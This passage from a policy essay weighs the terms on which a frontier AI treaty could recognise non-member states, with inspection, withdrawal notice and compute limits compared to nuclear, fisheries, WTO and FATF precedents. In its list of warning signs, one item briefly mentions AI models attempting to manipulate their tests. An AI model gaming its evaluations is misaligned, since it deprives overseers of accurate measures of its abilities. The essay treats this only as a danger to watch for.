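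India, Israel and Pakistan are between these extremes. For 2024, the IAEA concluded only that the items under safeguards in those countries had remained in peaceful use. That conclusion did not cover India's eight unlisted power reactors. Analysts have to estimate those reactors' plutonium production from their size, much as they would for a country with no inspectors.

These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of engagement, because a state with less to hide is more likely to let inspectors in. Taiwan in the 1970s is some evidence against that explanation, since it was hiding a good deal when inspectors found the warning signs. Iran is a better test because the same country has given inspectors more access at some times than at others. It is an NPT member, so it also shows that joining a treaty does not guarantee access.

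Iran began applying the Additional Protocol provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, in response to the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal. It also stopped following a rule that requires early notice of new nuclear plants. The IAEA said that this decision significantly reduced its ability to verify whether the programme was entirely peaceful. After the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, the inspectors also lost track of Iran's declared enriched uranium. They had been unable to verify it for nearly a year, according to a text before the agency's board (IAEA, 2026). They knew from earlier inspections how much there had been, but could not confirm what had happened to it since.

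China's representative, Li (2026), blamed the attackers for the lost access, telling the board in *H.E. Ambassador Li Song's Statement under the agenda item 5(f) on Iran* that two rounds of strikes on safeguarded facilities had "severely obstructed" cooperation. China is Iran's partner and signed a joint statement with it at the same meeting, so its account is not neutral. Still, inspection had not protected Iran's sites, which gives states outside an AI treaty another reason to hide their data centres if the treaty allows force, as the MIRI draft does.

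Inspectors could make a bigger difference for AI than for nuclear weapons. The outside country in the earlier example has 5,000 H100s and claims only to run existing models. If members exclude it, they may learn from sales records how many chips it bought and see the building in satellite images. They could not learn from either whether the chips had been used for a banned run over the past six days. Inspectors with cameras, registers and limited connections could check much of the claim, though only for the chips they knew about.

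### Consent that the outsider can withdraw

If a state outside the treaty invites inspectors and later sends them home, their past work keeps some value, because members know how many chips the country had when the inspectors left and can add later purchases to that count. A sudden withdrawal also gives members a warning they would not get from a state that never admitted inspectors. The warning is ambiguous, because the government may be planning to cheat or may be angry about something else.

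How useful the warning is depends on time. Let n be the notice the outsider must give before inspections end, t the time a banned run would take, and r the time members need to stop it. If the monitoring is good enough to catch cheating during the notice period, members can act in time when

n + t ≥ r.

Suppose members need 60 days to respond. A country with 1,000 H100s takes 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so it would have to give at least 31 days' notice before ending inspections. A country with 100,000 H100s takes seven hours, so it would have to give almost 60 days' notice. Without notice, it could finish the run before members had arranged a meeting.

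Members also need a response that works within r. Refusing to sell more chips does not affect the ones the country already has, but members can cut off rented computing power the same day.

Existing nuclear agreements make consent to inspection harder to withdraw. India cannot end its safeguards agreement alone. Taiwan, the United States or the IAEA can end their three-way safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/158, on six months' notice, but safeguards continue on plutonium that Taiwan has already produced until the IAEA releases it. An AI agreement could similarly keep inspectors' rights over chips supplied while it was in force. It could not do the same for a finished model, because a developer can copy it in secret and inspectors could not be sure of finding every copy.

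If a state has signed a binding safeguards agreement, other governments can call a refusal of inspections a breach and act on it together, even if the state never joined the treaty. They have no breach to cite when an outsider withdraws from a voluntary arrangement. Under INFCIRC/158, for example, the IAEA's board can find Taiwan in non-compliance, and any party can take a dispute to arbitration. A binding agreement alone does not guarantee access, however. Iran was still bound by its safeguards agreement when the inspectors lost access.

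Taiwan has been free since 1971 to end the agreement with six months' notice and has never done so. Withdrawing would have endangered its nuclear supplies and its relations with the one government committed to helping it defend itself. A state outside an AI treaty that had its own chip factories and needed no protector would risk much less by withdrawing from an agreement with identical terms.

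## Terms on which a frontier AI treaty could recognise an outsider

The members of an AI treaty could write the terms for outsiders into its text, so that they would not have to improvise when a state asks for chips. Governments have already tried most of the possible terms in other fields.

### The cases side by side

| Outsider | Why it was outside | What it received | How others checked its conduct | Could members take the benefit back? | Did it join later? | Main objection |
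|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, nuclear trade | Joining meant disarming | Uranium and reactors | IAEA inspection of the plants India listed | Suppliers could stop selling, but the exemption has no expiry date | No | India did not meet the conditions NPT members had set in 1995 |
| Colombia and other late ratifiers, ozone treaty | Slow ratification | Trade in the controlled chemicals | The states' own figures | Yes, most exemptions lapsed within about a year | Yes, all of them | Little on record, though members closed the general offer in 1993 |
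| China, missile exports | Undecided in the 1990s; some members opposed its application in 2004 | Relief from American sanctions | American intelligence | Yes, through new sanctions | No | Supplies to Pakistan continued |
| Cooperators in the Atlantic and southern bluefin tuna commissions | Some preferred the status, and the rules kept others out | A limited catch | Catch reports and yearly reviews | Yes | Five of eleven | Cooperators fished without owing dues |
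| Taiwan, nuclear inspections | Lost its place in the IAEA in 1971 | American nuclear supplies | IAEA inspectors and American experts | Yes, on six months' notice | It cannot | None that stopped the inspections |

In every row, the members or the United States controlled something the outsider wanted, such as uranium, refrigerants, satellite licences or a market for tuna. The cases differ most in how others checked the outsider and how easily they could withdraw the benefit.

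Outsiders responded best when they could lose something at the next decision. Four applicants sent the Pacific tuna commission their missing files before its yearly vote, and Taiwan scrapped more than a hundred fishing ships after ICCAT cut its quota. India has little reason to amend its separation plan because its exemption never comes up for renewal. But India and China were also the most powerful outsiders in the table, and powerful states can demand loose terms and ignore strict ones. An AI treaty would have the same difficulty with the outsiders whose conduct matters most.

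### Criteria, inspection and access

The nuclear suppliers exempted India by name, and Pakistan never learned what it had to do to get the same exemption. An AI treaty should set out what any outsider must do to be recognised, as the ozone treaty does. The outsider would follow the members' limits on training, declare its chips, admit inspectors and refuse to supply outsiders that do none of this. Members would lose their discretion if these conditions were published, because they would have to recognise even a state they distrust if it met every condition, or break their own rule.

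India also chose which reactors to open to inspectors. An outsider with that choice could open the data centres that serve customers and train models in the others. Outsiders should therefore accept the same inspections as members, covering every cluster large enough that a member would have to declare it, including military ones. A binding agreement should set out these duties, so that refusing an inspection counts as a breach. Some governments will reject these terms, and they may be the ones that members most want to inspect. Members also cannot ask outsiders to accept more than they accept themselves. If the United States and China kept inspectors out of their own military data centres, equal terms would let every outsider do the same.

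Recognised outsiders should get visibly less than members, unlike India, which got fuel guarantees that no non-nuclear member of the NPT had. Outsiders could buy ordinary processors, replace worn-out chips and rent computing power, but they could not enlarge their own clusters or share in the members' joint ones. In the payoff model, the reluctant state accepts full inspection in return for 80 to 90 percent of a member's access, while the willing state is still better off inside the treaty. Nobody can measure those percentages for a real government, and if members guess too low, the outsider will refuse the offer and admit no inspectors.

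### Votes, terms and the way in

The fisheries commissions give cooperating non-members no vote. An AI treaty could do the same, because members can reserve votes for themselves without reducing safety. A recognised state would then be bound by rules that others could tighten without its consent. It would need early notice of changes and a right to leave if it objected to them, but inspections would continue until its withdrawal notice period ended. Withholding the vote also gives states little incentive to join if ordinary members have no real vote either, as in the MIRI draft.

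Recognition should last for a fixed term, perhaps two years, so that members can correct a deal that has become too generous. The ozone treaty's later exemptions also had to be short, though that was because they covered a delay in ratifying. But few companies will build a data centre in a country whose recognition could lapse after two years, and every renewal gives some member a chance to demand an unrelated favour. Members could reduce both problems by promising to judge renewals on the inspection record alone.

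Bolivia, Guyana and Suriname have been cooperators in ICCAT for most of a decade or more, although all three could join. The World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, requires every observer except the Holy See to start negotiations to join within five years, according to its 2006 list of members and observers. According to WTO (2020), Turkmenistan became an observer in July 2020 on the understanding that it would apply within that time. In February 2022, members set up a working party on its accession.

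The WTO's deadline applies only to starting negotiations. Equatorial Guinea applied in 2007, but the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) describes it as only then submitting the memorandum on its trade rules, which is the first step in the process. The deadline applied to 31 observers on the 2006 list, and 14 of them had joined by the end of 2024. The value of membership also gives observers a reason to join. A WTO brochure (2015) cites the steady growth in members as a sign that exclusion has greater disadvantages than joining.

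An AI treaty could require an outsider that is able to join to apply within five years and then to meet a deadline for each later step, such as passing the necessary laws. Delays caused by members should not count against the outsider. Türkiye, for example, has kept Cyprus out of the Missile Technology Control Regime for years. But if the outsider misses a deadline, members must either end its recognition, which might also end inspections there, or show that they will not enforce the deadline.

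Recognition should also end automatically if the outsider breaches its terms. The United States was slow to make a finding on China's missiles in Pakistan, which suggests that a government with other interests at stake should not decide whether a breach has occurred. An AI treaty should leave that decision to an inspectorate with no trade or alliance to protect. If the inspectorate reported a banned training run or a blocked inspection, the outsider would lose access to chip sales and rented computing power that day, and only a vote of the members could restore it.

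Automatic penalties make mistakes more damaging. The United States was wrong about the cargo of the *Yinhe*, and an inspectorate could be wrong about a data centre. The outsider would need a hearing within days, and the penalty for a late report should be much lighter than for a banned training run. Its duty to admit inspectors should continue after its benefits stop. Otherwise members would be unable to monitor its chips when they had most reason to.

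### One standard for members and outsiders

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has judged states outside its membership for more than two decades. It has 39 members and sets standards for laws against money laundering and terrorist financing. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow the same standards. Assessors grade each country's laws from compliant to non-compliant and judge how well the country applies them. A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve, and FATF publicly lists it if it does too little.

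Most listed countries are on the "grey list", which means they have committed to an action plan with deadlines (FATF, 2026). In June 2026 FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq, and removed Algeria and Namibia after visiting both. Members face the same treatment. FATF (2025) reported that Belgium and Malaysia were the first members assessed in its new round. At the same meeting it took South Africa, also a member, off the grey list.

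FATF's standards are not legally binding, and the list imposes no penalty on most of the countries on it. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that the penalty comes from banks. Regulators fine banks that do not check risky customers closely, and the list gives banks a simple way to decide which countries are risky. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, and that country's banks then press their government to change the law.

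Morse tested the link to banking with quarterly figures on banks' cross-border liabilities from 2010 to 2015. She compared each country's figures when it was on the list with those when it was not, controlling for other influences on lending, and found that listing was associated with a significant fall. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) reran the test in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* and found that it covered only 10 of the 47 listed countries, because the model dropped every observation that lacked a figure for any control variable. That left 656 of 3,288 observations. When they removed the controls, the fall remained for the 10 countries but disappeared when all 47 were included. They also found no effect on foreign portfolio investment.

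Their test also has a weakness, because the version with all 47 countries leaves out other influences on lending. Still, it gives reason to doubt that money generally leaves listed countries. It does not show that governments ignore the list, since they may respond to an expected loss that never comes.

In a talk on her later book, Morse said that almost every listed country had a strong law against terrorist financing within 60 months, against about a quarter of unlisted countries. She said listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of listing, because passing such laws is how a country gets off the list. But the listed countries started further behind, with no strong laws in 2009, and still overtook unlisted ones such as Germany and Brazil. Morse's *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) discusses the few "laggard states" that did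 not change their laws, in a passage about Iran and North Korea. By 2020, Iran and North Korea were also the only countries against which FATF had ever called for countermeasures, according to Case-Ruchala and Nance.

New laws do not always change behaviour. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) found that FATF's assessments, which come before any listing, raised detected money-laundering cases by 31 percent but had no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking or fraud. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* reports that terrorism was still increasing in listed countries three years after listing, although countries with a growing terrorism problem may be more likely to be listed. An AI inspectorate that graded only legislation could get similar results, so it should also grade what inspectors find at the data centres.

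Poorer countries have complained about FATF's system from the start. The World Bank and the IMF strongly criticised its first list, which named 24 jurisdictions in 2000 and 2001, and FATF suspended that process in 2006. Al-Jarani makes the complaint in the title of *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win*. Morse asks why Fiji, with little financial crime, should need the same laws as a financial centre. She also points out that even if only a tiny share of the money in the American banking system is dirty, it may exceed all the dirty money in a small country. Banks left Vanuatu and Nauru altogether for a time, which FATF did not intend and could not easily reverse.

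An AI treaty could avoid part of this by grading only countries that have something to inspect. A country with no cluster above the declaration threshold would only have to sign a short statement. The inspectorate would grade every other country, member or not, on the same published scale. Some members would then get worse grades than some outsiders, which would embarrass them, but outsiders would have little reason to trust the grades if members were not held to the same scale.

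### A middle power running imported chips

Suppose a country such as Brazil could join the treaty but stays out because its parliament is reluctant. It has 5,000 imported H100s, which it uses to run existing models. Under the terms above, it keeps its data centre under the same monitoring as a member's and can replace its chips one for one. If one of its universities wants to train a model that needs approval, the university applies through the same procedure as one in a member state. After five years, the country must apply for membership or lose its right to replacement chips.

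The terms suit this country well, but the members' threat to stop selling it chips is weaker than it looks. If chips last five years and the country bought its 5,000 evenly over time, it has to replace 1,000 a year. Two years after members cut it off, it would still have 3,000, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in under ten days. Refusing to sell chips can punish a breach but comes too late to prevent one, so members would need a physical limit on the connections between the chips from the first day of recognition.

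The country must also want the deal. If it can already buy American chips without any limit on what it trains, as the UAE government can, recognition would only add inspections. The United States would have to put the treaty's conditions into its own export licences before the treaty's offer to outsiders could have much effect.

### Taiwan

Several of the terms are meant to make joining more attractive, so they make no sense for a territory that cannot join. Giving Taiwan less access than members get, or setting it a deadline to apply, would punish it for other governments' views of its status.

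According to the WTO's brochure, a territory that is not a state can join the WTO if it fully controls its own trade policy. Taiwan joined on that basis in January 2002, three weeks after China. Curaçao, which is part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands, also applied under this rule. An AI treaty could admit any territory that controls its own data centres and chip exports. China accepted such a rule for trade but might not accept one in a security treaty.

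If China refused, the members could recognise Taiwan, giving it a full member's access in return for full inspection, and renew the recognition based only on Taiwan's record. They would want more from Taiwan than from any other outsider. Besides limiting its own AI training, Taiwan would have to record each advanced chip its factories made and refuse to ship chips to buyers the treaty excluded. It would want the right to reject individual inspectors, since a leak from its factories could help Chinese competitors.

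Automatic penalties would be difficult to use against Taiwan, because members that stopped buying its chips after a breach would immediately hurt themselves. They could instead withhold new chipmaking machines, which would delay Taiwan's next generation of factories without closing its existing ones. Taiwan's security still depends on the United States, as it did in the 1970s, so American displeasure would probably matter more to Taiwan than anything in the treaty.

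### A leading AI power that stays out

If the United States refused to join, members would have to ask an outsider for hardware, because American companies design most AI chips. If China refused, it would have less hardware to withhold, but its developers publish capable models that companies in member states can download and use. In either case the outsider would hold the goods, which the members held in the older cases, and it could offer chips or models to any member willing to leave.

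Most of these terms would not work if the outsider were a leading AI power. It will not accept inspection unless it can inspect the members in return, it does not need their chips, and it will not follow rules that it cannot vote on. The members can still offer their own restraint, because the outsider also has something to fear from a race. Both sides would then accept the same limits and have the same inspection rights, which would require a separate agreement rather than a recognised status under the treaty.

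Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes an agreement of roughly this kind. She used to chair FATF's Risk Group and headed Israel's authority against money laundering. The two governments, she argues, do not need to agree on values or on how fast AI should develop, only on which catastrophes to avoid and when to brake. They would settle in advance on warning signs, such as these:

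- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research on their own
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- a sharp advance towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- an unusual jump in computing power
- ways of working that leave people unable to see what the systems are doing

If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than the safeguards, each side would slow or pause specified steps before reaching that ability. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but she wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the rational choice.

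A rival government could observe only one of Wagman's warning signs from outside, the jump in computing power, and only roughly. The others appear inside a company's own systems. Wagman grants that independent evaluators placed in the companies would not by themselves tell Washington what Beijing was doing. The two governments would have to let each other's experts, or neutral ones, read the evaluators' reports. Penalising cheating is a harder problem. FATF's list worked on countries that feared losing access to foreign banks, and neither the United States nor China depends on the other in quite that way. The best penalty either could impose is to resume its own development, which would restart the race both wanted to avoid.

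A single missed violation could also do more damage than in any of the older cases. A fisheries commission that misses some illegal catch can lower the next year's quota, and a country that hides enough plutonium for one bomb still faces larger arsenals. A leading AI power could finish a banned run within hours and copy the model before anyone noticed. If the treaty's limit is in the right place, one such model might be dangerous enough to defeat the agreement's purpose. If inspectors caught 95 percent of banned runs and twenty governments each attempted one, the probability that at least one escaped detection would be about 64 percent, assuming the chances were independent.

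### The case for recognising nobody

Those odds support an argument against recognising any outsider. Manheim (2026) writes in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* that the possible advantage from building superintelligence first is so large that any treaty would be vulnerable to defection. An outsider faces the same temptation but hasn't accepted a member's duties on research and withdrawal. Recognition gives it replacement chips, skilled operators and a respectable reason for owning a large cluster. It can use foreign chips for the work that inspectors see and keep any it makes itself for work that they don't, just as imported uranium frees India's own for other uses. Members reassured by clean inspection reports may also stop pressing it to join. On this view, the inspections that India accepted were worth having because the world could survive an imperfect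 result, but it may not survive one under an AI treaty.

This argument is right about new chips. If a country has no large cluster and could join the treaty, members gain nothing by helping it build one outside the treaty, so they should refuse to help.

The case for refusing to deal with outsiders is much weaker when a country already has the chips. Refusal leaves its 5,000 H100s in place without inspectors. The temptation Manheim describes is also just as great for members, and Iraq, Libya and Syria all cheated on treaties they had joined. If inspectors cannot catch a banned training run in time, joining the treaty does not solve the problem, and nobody should keep a large cluster. If they can, members are safer with inspectors in the outsider's data centre.

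Members can't simply wait for a ban to make an outsider's chips useless, because chips last for years and better algorithms keep reducing the number needed. Recognition should therefore bring the outsider's existing chips under inspection without supplying new ones. Members would lose some willing customers, and some outsiders would reject an offer with no room for growth, but the offer would no longer help anyone build the capacity that the treaty is meant to limit.

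### When the treaty lifts its limits

Most proposals for limiting AI development treat the limits as temporary. Finke distinguishes conditions for raising the limit from conditions for ending the agreement, and prefers raising the limit gradually. He reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. States could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

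When the members raise their limit, they should raise it for recognised outsiders on the same day. An outsider still held to 10^24 FLOP while members trained at 10^25 would have a strong reason to expel the inspectors. A higher limit would also be easier to police, because a run on 5,000 H100s would need 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, compared with six days for 10^24.

The outsider would have no vote on whether the conditions had been met, so it would need to be able to check them itself. Finke ranks accuracy as the most important quality of a condition and puts ease of verification below the protection of sovereignty. For outsiders, ease of verification should rank higher. A council of experts might judge the danger most accurately, but a government with no seat on it could suspect that the members had timed the decision to suit their own companies. One of Finke's options is a list of mathematical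 problems whose solution would provide a foundation for safe AI. Such a list might capture the danger less well, but any country with good mathematicians could check a proof.

A known end date creates another difficulty. Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to expire would use the remaining time to prepare. Recognised outsiders would do the same, for instance by requesting more replacement chips than they needed. The ban on enlarging clusters should therefore apply to both members and outsiders until the last day.

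If the treaty ends because the danger has passed, the outsider's limits and inspections should end with it. India's safeguards continue indefinitely, but plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands of years. Inspecting chips would serve no purpose once anyone was free to train any model. Only the inspectors' duty to protect trade secrets should continue.

The treaty might also collapse because a member left to race a rival. A recognised outsider that had kept its promises would then still be bound by limits that others had dropped. It should receive the same notice of withdrawal as the members (four months under Finke's proposal, twelve under the MIRI draft), and its obligations should lapse when that notice runs out. Without this assurance, a cautious government would hide some chips from the start.
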